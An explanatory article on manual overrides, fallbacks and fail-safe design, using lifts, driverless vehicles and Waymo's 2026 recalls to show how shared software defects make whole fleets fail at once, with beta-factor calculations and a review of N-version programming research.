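# Manual overrides, fallbacks and the risk that a whole fleet of automated systems fails at once

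## What are manual overrides, fallbacks and fail-safe designs?

A manual override is a control that lets a person replace an automated system's commands with their own while it is running. A fallback is a reduced mode of operation, manual or automatic, used when the normal system is unavailable. Engineers build both into lifts, trains, aircraft, power stations and automated cars, usually alongside fail-safe designs, in which a fault puts the machine in a state where it can stay without causing harm.

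All of this matters for a single machine, but it matters more for a fleet, meaning many machines or software instances that run the same system, whether or not they share a location. Hundreds of driverless taxis or thousands of office computers may run identical software, so one defect, bad update or lost connection can stop or misdirect all of them at once. Whether people can then take over depends on distinctions that everyday words such as "backup" tend to blur. A passenger lift is a simple example that shows most of them.

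### A lift loses power

In normal service, an elevator's motor turns a grooved wheel that moves the ropes, which move the car, while a controller works out which floor to serve next. A brake acts on the same shaft as the motor. Elevator World's *Give Me a Brake*, a trade article, describes the usual principle. Coil springs press a plate against a friction disc and hold the shaft still. To release the brake, a current turns a coil into an electromagnet, which pulls the plate away and lets the shaft rotate. If the current stops, the springs close the brake again.

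If an elevator loses power between floors, the magnet holding its brake open releases, springs close the brake and the car stops. This works without a sensor to detect the fault or a program to select a response.

The brake cannot hold the car if the ropes fail. In case this happens, the European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014), which sets safety requirements for lifts, requires a separate device that prevents free fall and is independent of the car's suspension. Even if the car is fully loaded and falling as fast as the installer thinks possible, the device must stop it, and gently enough not to harm the people inside. The lift must also be unable to start unless this device is in its working position.

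The passengers are now unhurt but stuck, so the directive also covers the time after the stop. The car needs enough ventilation for a long wait. It also needs emergency lighting and a two-way link to a rescue service, both of which must work without the normal power supply. There must also be a way to get people out, such as a hand release. Elevator World's *The Application of Electromechanical Spring-Set Brakes in MRL Machines* describes how a hand release lets a person open the brake without powering the coil. In some lifts a cable runs from the brake to a lever in a hallway panel. The rescuer opens the brake briefly, lets the car drift, and closes the brake again, repeating this until the car reaches a landing. The car drifts down if it is heavier than its counterweight and up if it is lighter.

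The hand release in this sequence served as a fallback, not an override, because the controller was dead. Firefighters use an actual override when they take over a lift whose controller still works. The European Union requires lifts that may be used during a fire to give rescue teams priority control, so that their commands displace calls from the landings. Both arrangements are commonly called "manual overrides", but the firefighters' priority needs working control circuits, whereas the hand release does not even need electricity.

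### The emergency stop

An emergency stop is narrower than either of these, because it only lets a person stop the machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop. It must then override every other function of the machine in every operating mode, but must not impair protective functions such as the release of trapped people. The stop lasts until someone resets it by hand, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

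ISO adds that people should not have to think about what will follow before they press the button. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller has no time for that, so the designer has to make sure beforehand that the stop creates no new hazard. The standard requires the button to complement guards and other safeguards, not replace them, and exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

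### Safe states and what "fail-safe" covers

That exemption suggests that stopping is not always a safe remedy. A safe state is a condition in which a machine can remain without causing harm, such as a lift at rest with its brake closed. A design is fail-safe if a fault brings the machine to such a state. An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state immediately, so its critical systems need to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault, perhaps at reduced performance.

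Engineers define these terms differently. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature on road vehicles and found that some authors expect a fail-operational system to carry on as normal after a fault, while others expect it to keep going only until it reaches a defined stopping condition. Their own scheme classifies a system by its state under a given combination of faults. A system that is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job is fail-safe, and one that is not in a safe state is "fail-unsafe". A system that is in a safe state and still does its job is fail-operational if it can perform as well as a fault-free system, and "fail-degraded" if it cannot. It is also common to call a system fail-operational when it provides only reduced service.

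Their steering example shows that a part and the system containing it can fall into different categories. A car steers purely by electronics, with two motors acting on the steering rack. One motor develops a fault and drops to zero torque, which is fail-safe behaviour for that motor. If the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only some of that torque, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If it cannot supply enough to drive safely, the steering is unsafe, even though the faulty motor was fail-safe.

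Stolte and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's position that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. The lift brake, for example, is fail-safe against a loss of power, but lubricant on the lining can make it slip, and a jammed release mechanism can hold it open.

### The vocabulary of automated vehicles

Road vehicles need more terms because a stopped car can still obstruct others. The usual source is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known in the industry as J3016 and published by SAE International, an engineers' association. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, according to what the system does and what people must still do.

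In J3016, fallback is the response when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably, or when the vehicle leaves the conditions the system was designed for. A person may respond by resuming driving. Otherwise, the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

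Level 3 and Level 4 systems differ in who is responsible for the fallback. A Level 3 system does all the driving within its design conditions, but it relies on a "fallback-ready user", a person who must respond when the system issues a request to intervene. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request to give the person time to take over. A Level 4 system must perform the fallback itself. After a failure, it might switch on the hazard lights, steer to the shoulder, park and summon help. Some Level 3 cars can do the same where there is a clear shoulder, but not on a bridge without one. They remain at Level 3 because they cannot guarantee the result.

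A Level 4 vehicle does not have to let its occupants take over driving, and SAE International notes that designers may rule this out to reduce the risk of a crash. If the vehicle has a steering wheel and pedals, the driving system may delay the handover, for example until the car has finished a tight curve or left a closely spaced convoy. A vehicle without driving controls may have an emergency stop lever. When a passenger pulls it, the driving system pulls the vehicle over or stops it in its path. In each of these cases the driving system carries out the person's command, so it must still be working for the command to take effect.

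SAE International uses a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for when the driving system does not work. This is a vehicle function, outside the driving system, that brings the car to a controlled stop wherever it is. At Level 4 it is meant for rare catastrophes, such as the loss of backup power after the main supply has failed. J3016 does not count it as fallback, because the driving system can no longer perform one.

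How safe a minimal risk condition is depends on where the vehicle ends up. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, an entry in a European taxonomy, gives the examples of a motorway car with a minor sensor fault, which might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor, which might halt at once. The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under draft guidance to those rules, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, anywhere from its own traffic lane to the nearest parking spot.

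A car in a live lane may be in the way, unlike one in a parking spot. Stolte and colleagues therefore conclude that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily a safe state, although at least one draft standard has treated the two as the same. Recent UN drafting has moved to a more modest phrase. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a summary of one proposed amendment, records that "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre".

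### Help from a distance

Many driverless vehicles can also call on people in an operations centre. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, used an example to explain the difference between remote driving and remote assistance. A driverless vehicle finds its lane blocked by a double-parked car, can pass only by crossing the centre line into oncoming traffic, and signals the operations centre. In remote driving, a person there steers the vehicle around the obstacle using its cameras and a joystick, while in remote assistance the person sends an instruction and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

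A remote driver has the authority to overrule the automation on steering and speed, while a remote assistant only supplies information or advice, such as a new path around roadworks or confirmation that the object ahead is an empty bag. Wendling said that a vehicle which needs remote driving in her example is at Level 3, and one which needs only remote assistance is at Level 4. However, J3016 shows that a Level 4 vehicle can also involve a remote driver. It gives the example of a delivery vehicle that parks itself after a failure and that a remote driver then brings back to the depot. The vehicle had completed its own fallback, so it did not depend on the remote driver to reach a stop.

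| Means of intervention | Who acts | Is the automation running? | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual override | A person with access to the control | Yes, but the person's command displaces its own | Direct the machine, as far as the control allows |
| Emergency stop | Anyone within reach of the device | Usually, up to the moment of the stop | Stop the machine and, later, reset it |
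| Human fallback | A person able to do the work | No, or it is about to hand over | Continue by reduced means, or bring the machine to rest |
| Automatic fallback | The machine | Yes, in whole or in part | Wait, or deal with the stopped machine |
| Remote assistance | A person at a distance | Yes, and it does all the driving | Answer a query or propose a path |

### Random and systematic faults

The kind of fault partly determines which of these means will still work. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on safety at work, distinguishes two kinds in control equipment. Random hardware failures come from physical faults such as wear and tear and occur at unpredictable times. Systematic faults, which include software errors, come from errors in a system's specification or design. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, which reproduces an international standard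 on safety calculations, describes bugs as faults that exist from the start and cause a failure when particular input data activate them.

A worn brake lining in a lift is a random fault. It affects one lift, and a technician can fix it by replacing the lining. If the controller software mishandles a certain date, however, every lift with that software has the fault from the day of installation, and all of them may stop on the same morning. Replacing a controller with another of the same model would not fix the fault.

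A spare part is little help if it has the same fault as the part it backs up. The European Union requires a lift suspended by ropes or chains to have at least two independent ones, each with its own anchorage, which protects passengers if one wears through. But if the installer has specified ropes that are too weak for the load, all of them are too weak, and the passengers depend on the device that does not rely on the ropes. A power cut or a lost data link can also disable several machines at once, even if nothing is wrong with the machines themselves. How much such shared causes add to the risk has to be calculated.

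A backup helps only if it survives whatever broke the main system. A person with a separate control may be such a backup.

Safety engineers already apply a strict version of this condition to automatic protection. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, counts a layer of protection as independent only if it can be shown to have no potential for common-cause failure with any other layer the designers claim. A common-cause failure is the failure of several units through one shared cause.

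## Why do copies of one system fail together, and how much does that change the risk?

Engineers explain a common-cause failure by its root cause, which is why a unit failed at all, and its coupling factor, which is why other units failed with it. Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, describe a coupling factor as a property that exposes several items to the same root cause.

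In a fleet, the root cause is often a latent defect, which has no effect until something triggers it. The lift controllers that mishandle a certain date all encounter the trigger at the same midnight. If they instead mishandled a rare sequence of button presses, every copy would still have the defect, but one lift might stop in March and another in October. The damage therefore depends on both the defect and how its trigger spreads.

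In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teaching slides from a Norwegian university, Rausand and Lundteigen look for coupling factors by identifying what the units have in common, such as design, hardware, software, procedures, maintenance staff or location. Removing one of these can leave the others in place. A backup computer in another city is safe from a fire at the main site, but not from a fault in a program that both computers run on the same data. In 2023, a single flight plan stopped both the main and backup flight-plan computers of the UK's air traffic service.

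Fleets that stay connected to their maker have further coupling factors. An update can put a new defect into every copy within hours, including copies that had run well for years. If every machine depends on the same cloud service, an outage can stop them all, much as losing a shared power supply would. An attacker who finds a weakness in one copy can exploit it in all of them, and the rarity of its trigger in normal use then gives little protection. For example, an attacker can choose when to send every car a malformed message that none would receive by chance in ten years.

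### Shared causes and chain reactions

Units can also fail in sequence. In what Rausand calls a cascading failure, the first item to fail shifts its load to others nearby, which fail in turn and pass the load on again. When a line in a power grid disconnects, for example, its current moves to neighbouring lines, and any that were already near their limits may disconnect too, even though nothing was wrong with them.

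In a common-cause failure, saving the first unit would not save the second. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider perhaps the most comprehensive, therefore excludes cascades. It requires each failure to be "first-in-line", arising from the shared cause and not from another unit's breakdown. Not everyone separates the two so strictly, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that common-cause failure still has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. The distinction is useful because spare capacity, or a switch that isolates the first failed unit, can halt a cascade but does nothing about a defect that all the units already contain.

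A single event can involve both mechanisms. On 4 July 2026, traffic from crowds leaving San Francisco's fireworks trapped a number of electric robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that the cars apparently idled until their batteries were flat and then stopped in the road. Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to clear them.

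This explanation doesn't require a software defect, since a car without one also stops when its battery is empty. The coupling factor was the cars' surroundings. They were in the same jam on the same evening, and they all ran on batteries. Waymo might have prevented the trouble by keeping cars away from the fireworks or sending only well-charged ones, so its planning may have been at fault. But the jam in San Francisco didn't increase the risk to a Waymo in Phoenix that night, as a bad update would have. According to Trock, the dead cars also made the gridlock worse, which presumably drained the batteries of other cars stuck behind them. If so, part of the event was a cascade.

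### Failing at once and failing alike

Common-cause failures can happen at different times. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish failures that follow a shock, which hits all the units at once, from those that follow a rise in stress such as heat or vibration, which may take effect over a longer period. Rausand gives the example of a room with several gas detectors where the air becomes more humid. Every detector becomes more likely to fail, but a long time may pass between failures.

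The period within which failures count as one event depends on what the units are for. Smith and Watson suggest a critical period, such as the time an aircraft spends in the air. For automatic shutdown systems in industrial plants, Lundteigen and Rausand proposed in 2007 that the failures should fall between the same two inspections. This makes sense because a technician who finds one dead sensor at an inspection can replace it before a second fails. For a fleet of vehicles, a natural choice is the time the operator needs to notice a failure and hold back the other vehicles.

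When many robotaxis halted at the same time in Wuhan, nobody could use the first stoppage to prevent the rest. In 2026, Waymo cars with the same software also made similar mistakes in freeway construction zones, but on different days.

In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and entered an active work zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided in June to conduct a recall.

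The filing covers 3,871 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them have the defect, as expected of a flaw in shared software. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. But the filing lists only thirteen entries into construction zones, because the defect mattered only when a car met a certain sort of closure.

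The shared program also made the repair quick, whereas human drivers would each have to learn separately. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had it on every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. According to the later recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

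All three cars had driven into the same closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in an online compilation of such cases, reports that they entered "on separate occasions" but gives no times. Each car made the same mistake when it reached the closure, while Waymos elsewhere carried on as normal. No common shock struck the three, whatever the interval between them. Three human drivers might also have misread those cones, but one driver's error would have been weaker evidence of what the next would do than one Waymo's error was.

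The following day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass police during a traffic break. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it, often so that a crew can clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*). The robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

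From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying that their repeated entries into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return. The order applied only to California, but Waymo also took its cars off freeways in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

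On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over the closed lanes that covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. The interim remedy was to keep them off freeways while Waymo worked on a permanent one. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from these events.

Thousands of cars lost access to the freeway because a handful made mistakes. That was a reasonable response to a shared defect, because when one copy misreads a closure, the others might too, including those that have never encountered one. If Waymo had run several unrelated driving systems, withdrawing one of them might have been enough.

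The autumn incidents may have had a different cause from those in the spring, since two defects can produce the same behaviour. But they show that a fix can reach every copy at once and still be inadequate. Waymo's cars have also passed stopped school buses, and Claims Journal reports that most of these violations came after the company said it had deployed a remedy. NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed.

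An operator can act between repeated failures, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving in April and May, but a larger fleet leaves less time to do so. If one robotaxi an hour passes a badly marked closure, the operator may have time to act before the second one arrives, but if one passes every thirty seconds, dozens may enter before anyone reacts, much like a simultaneous failure.

### The beta-factor model

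To see how much a shared cause adds to the risk, engineers first work out the risk without one. Two failures are independent if one does not change the probability of the other. The chance that both units are in a failed state is then the product of their separate chances. The true chance is higher than this product if one failure makes the other more likely, as with a common cause. It can also be lower, and Rausand mentions machines that heat or shake each other, where one is less likely to fail while the other is down for repair.

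K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975 to account for common causes, and Rausand and Lundteigen think it may be the most commonly used approach across industries. It divides a unit's failure rate, λ, into two parts. One part consists of failures that affect that unit alone. The other consists of failures from a cause that strikes all the similar units together. The beta factor, β, is the shared part as a fraction of the total:

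β = shared failure rate ÷ λ

The shared failure rate is therefore βλ, and the independent failure rate is (1 − β)λ. If β is 0.1, then when a unit fails and the cause is not yet known, there is a 10% chance that the cause also disables the other units.

Suppose two redundant units each have a 0.001 probability of failing when needed, and either can do the job alone. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

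If β is 0.1, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. Each unit also has a probability of 0.0009 of failing on its own, so the chance of two separate failures is 0.0009 × 0.0009, or 0.00000081. The total is about 0.0001008, or roughly one in ten thousand. The pair is about a hundred times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent, although each unit is as reliable as before.

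Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding more identical units does little to reduce it. If failures were independent, a third unit would reduce the chance of total failure to one in a billion. The chance instead stays at about one in ten thousand, because the shared cause would disable all three units.

Better components also help less than one might expect. If the manufacturer eliminates every independent fault but none of the shared ones, each unit fails a tenth as often, but the chance of losing both units falls only from 0.0001008 to 0.0001. β rises from 0.1 to 1, because every remaining failure is a shared one. A very reliable unit can therefore have a high β, so β has to be read together with the failure rate.

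The same pattern appears in the formulas engineers use for safety equipment that sits idle until an emergency. Suppose a plant has two gas sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown, and technicians test both every τ hours. A fault stays hidden until the next test. At t hours after the last test, the chance that a given sensor has failed on its own is about (1 − β)λt, and the chance that both have done so is the square of that. The average of the square over the whole interval is [(1 − β)λτ]² ÷ 3. The chance of a hidden shared failure grows as βλt, and its average is βλτ ÷ 2. The average probability that the pair will not respond to a gas leak is approximately the sum:

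[(1 − β)λτ]² ÷ 3 + βλτ ÷ 2

If the plant instead installs three sensors and requires two of them to agree, there are three pairs whose failure would prevent a shutdown. The independent term is three times as large, but the shared term is still βλτ ÷ 2. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that in this model the shared term is the same however the sensors vote. More frequent tests reduce the shared term because they shorten the time a fault can stay hidden.

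### A fleet of a thousand vehicles

The same division of the failure rate shows how a fleet can have a good average record and still be liable to stop all at once. A fleet is not quite a set of redundant units, though, because passengers in a stopped taxi gain little if another taxi is still moving.

In a second invented example, 1,000 vehicles each have a probability of 0.001 of stopping in any given hour, and people clear every stopped vehicle before the next hour begins. If the failures are independent, one vehicle stops per hour on average, with none in some hours and two or three in others. Ten or more would stop in the same hour about once in nine million hours, or roughly once in a thousand years of continuous service.

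With a beta factor of 0.1, each vehicle has a probability of 0.0009 per hour of stopping on its own, which gives an average of 0.9 stopped vehicles per hour. There is also a probability of 0.0001 per hour that the shared cause stops all 1,000. This adds 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 to the average, so the total is again one per hour. But the whole fleet now stops about once every 10,000 hours, or fourteen months.

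| Invented fleet of 1,000 vehicles | Independent failures | Beta factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number stopped per hour | 1 | 1 |
| Expected stoppages in 10,000 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ten or more stopped in the same hour | About one hour in 9 million | About one hour in 10,000 |
| Whole fleet stopped in the same hour | Practically never | About one hour in 10,000 |

These fleets have the same number of stoppages per vehicle-hour and per mile, but their stoppages are not equally hard to deal with. A small recovery crew can handle 1,000 stopped cars over six weeks, but not in one hour, when the cars may also be blocking the crew's way.

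It is also hard to learn about the shared cause by accumulating more driving. After 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the fleet has completed a million vehicle-hours. That is a lot of evidence about ordinary stoppages, but only 1,000 hours of observation for a cause that strikes every vehicle together. There is about a 90% chance that the fleet-wide stoppage has not happened yet. If it has not, the record will show about 900 stoppages instead of 1,000, so the vehicles will look slightly safer than they are.

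Doubling the fleet would double the vehicle-hours but add no time for observing the shared cause. Even if fleet-wide stoppages happened every two weeks or so, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in the first six weeks.

Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if the figure is correct, it is weak evidence of how likely a bad update or a lost service is to affect every car at once. It also wouldn't reflect the construction-zone problem, since Waymo reported no collisions from those incidents. Mileage is more informative about triggers that cars meet one at a time, because the more freeway closures a fleet encounters, the sooner its operator will discover that the software handles them badly.

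A fleet with a shared defect does not necessarily do more harm overall than a varied one. If Waymo's cars really do crash so much less often, that benefit might outweigh the harm from an occasional mass stoppage. Human drivers are not fully independent either, since fog or black ice can affect dozens of them on the same road. But the average crash rate is not enough to compare the overall harm, because the harm from a mass stoppage depends on how many vehicles stop together and what they block.

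### How far to trust the numbers

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause always disables every unit. That may be accurate enough for a pair of sensors, but it is often wrong for a fleet. The July jam stranded only the Waymos in it, and the Burlingame closure caught three. Rausand distinguishes complete common-cause failures, where every item in the group fails, from partial ones, where several but not all fail. He associates complete failures with factors such as extreme environments and inputs that all the items depend on.

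Vesely proposed an alternative in 1977, the binomial failure rate model, in which shocks arrive at random and each unit has a certain chance of failing when one does. Suppose that a shock hits the invented fleet once every 1,000 hours on average and stops each vehicle with a probability of 0.1. The shared cause still accounts for a tenth of each vehicle's failures, and the average is still one stopped vehicle per hour. But about a hundred vehicles now stop together every six weeks, instead of all 1,000 every fourteen months. A beta factor of 0.1 fits both cases, even though a city would need to prepare for them differently.

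The beta-factor model assumes that a shared shock disables every unit, so it overestimates the risk of losing both of the two redundant units. If shocks come ten times as often but disable each unit only one time in ten, the chance of losing both is about one in 90,000, not one in 10,000. For a fleet, the same assumption overstates the size of a typical shared failure and understates how often a fairly large one will occur.

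The original model also applies to identical units with a constant failure rate. That assumption fits many electronic parts in mid-life fairly well, but it fits software poorly. A program that mishandles a certain date, for example, will not fail from that defect until that date, when it is certain to fail. Software's failure rate also changes with each new version and each new kind of road. A single value of β, averaged over all these conditions, may not describe any of them well.

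Finding a value is also a problem. Rausand and Lundteigen list three ways to do it: data from use, expert judgement and checklists. The nuclear industry has an international project, begun in 1994, to collect records of common-cause failures. There is much less data on fleet software because fleet-wide failures are rare. After one occurs, the developer normally corrects the defect, so the record describes a version that is no longer in use, and an estimate based on it may not apply to the current version.

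The remaining option is judgement, often guided by a scored checklist. Under a scheme that Humphreys proposed in 1987, an assessor marks a system from *a* (worst) to *e* (best) on eight subjects, including separation, similarity, complexity, procedures and training. Each mark has a set number of points, and the assessor divides the total by 50,000 to get β, which ranges from about 0.001 if all the marks are the best to about 0.3 if all are the worst. Experts chose the points, and the assessor judges which marks to give. In the example of the two redundant units, the best marks would put the chance of joint failure at about two in a million, and the worst at about three in ten thousand.

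IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a more detailed checklist of 37 questions. Twenty are about physical design, ten are about people and procedures, and the rest are about analysis and the environment. The assessor adds up the points for every "yes" and looks up the beta factor for that total. The factor is between 0.5% and 5% for the logic unit that decides whether to shut a plant down, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The 10% in the invented examples is at the top of the range for a sensor and double the maximum for a logic unit. These ranges are for components of industrial safety systems, so they don't show what the value would be for a thousand cars running one program.

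Rausand and Lundteigen report several criticisms of this checklist. Even designers find some of the questions hard to answer, such as whether all components are "conservatively rated". The scores seem rather arbitrary, and the standard does not explain them. The checklist gives a lot of credit for diversity, although some industries avoid it because it adds complexity and can lead to maintenance mistakes. Making one or two of the recommended improvements may not change β, so engineers have little reason to make them.

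A beta factor is most defensible as an allowance for shared causes that nobody has identified. Engineers can enter a known shared cause in the calculation as a separate event with its own probability. Rausand gives an example with two pressure sensors, adapted from work by Summers and Raney in 1999. Both sensors may fail by chance, but solids may also plug the pipe connection they share, or someone may miscalibrate both. A robotaxi operator could treat a server outage, a faulty map update and a citywide traffic jam the same way, and estimate how many cars each would stop and for how long.

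## Can varied software or staged updates stop a defect from being shared?

Engineers have two main ways to stop one software defect from affecting every unit at once. They can run programs written by different teams, in the hope that the teams made different mistakes. Or they can run a single program and release each update to a few machines before the rest.

### Programs that vote

In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, N teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on the same input, and a voter selects the majority answer. With three versions, a mistake in one does no harm if the other two are right.

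When two versions of a program disagree, the system may not be able to tell which is wrong, so it needs a safe way to respond. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still fly and land using backup procedures. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways used two programs for signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Neither system would respond if both programs made the same mistake.

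The case for N-version programming depended on the assumption that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. Knight and Leveson doubted this because people who solve the same hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places.

In the experiment, 27 students each wrote their own version of the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to check simulated radar points against fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle, and then decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every version.

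Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. A program had to produce 241 results for each input, and one wrong result counted as a failure. The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

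But on 1,255 inputs, at least two of the 27 programs failed, and on two of those inputs, eight did. If the failures had been independent, about 127 such inputs would have been expected, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with a recent repetition. The observed total was about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

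The shared mistakes were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two ways that three points can lie on a straight line. Separating the teams by distance did not help, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

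Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result, which came from one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines, written by students who mostly had little professional experience. They said that N-version programming might still work, but might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The Shape of Code notes that other researchers replicated the main finding, with varying proportions of shared faults.

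### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee had already published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Their model only requires some inputs to be harder than others; the teams don't have to copy each other or share a textbook.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) uses the example of an aircraft with computerised flight controls. Programmers are more likely to make mistakes in the code for landing in severe wind shear than in the code for level flight in calm air. If one of two versions of the software fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

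The model gives each input a difficulty, which is the proportion of all the programs that such teams might write that would fail on it. Suppose two teams work in complete isolation. On an input with difficulty θ, the chance that both versions fail is θ × θ. The chance of joint failure on a random input is therefore the average of θ² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives the formula that Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, set out:

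chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is implausible for any real program. Otherwise, isolated teams using the same methods should expect their programs to fail together more often than they would if the failures were independent.

Suppose that 1% of inputs each have a 10% chance of making a given version fail, and the other 99% never do. A version's average failure probability is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.001 × 0.001 of inputs, or one in a million. Because the same inputs are difficult for both versions, they actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Almost all of that 0.0001 comes from the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is 0.000099.

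This is nearly the same as the figure for two redundant units with a beta factor of 0.1. If one version fails, the input must be among the hard 1%, so the other version has a one-in-ten chance of failing too.

Voting would still help in this example. At least two of the three versions fail on about 2.8% of the hard inputs, so the three-version system fails on 0.028% of all inputs, compared with 0.1% for a single version. Voting therefore removes 72% of the failures, but it would remove more than 99% if the versions were independent.

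### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that work in different ways. A manager might require different programming languages or different testing methods, so that what is hard for one team is easy for the other. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, and the formula becomes:

chance that both fail = (average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

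The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the worked example, each version still fails on one input in a thousand, and the result depends on how much the two sets of hard inputs overlap.

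| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | How often both versions fail |
|---|---|
| 100% | One input in 10,000 |
| 50% | One in 20,000 |
| 1%, the overlap expected by chance | One in a million |
| None | Never |

In principle, diverse versions could therefore fail together less often than independent ones would. But Littlewood thought the negative covariance this requires was unlikely in practice, and a manager has no simple way to arrange it. Changing the programming language, for example, does not make wind shear easier to handle. Salako and Strigini also point out that using different methods does not by itself justify expecting an especially low rate of joint failure.

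Measuring how much two versions' failures overlap is also difficult. Littlewood notes that a real project usually has only two or three versions, too few to show how the population of possible programs behaves. If the versions are very reliable, their joint failures are also too rare to count. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical systems require.

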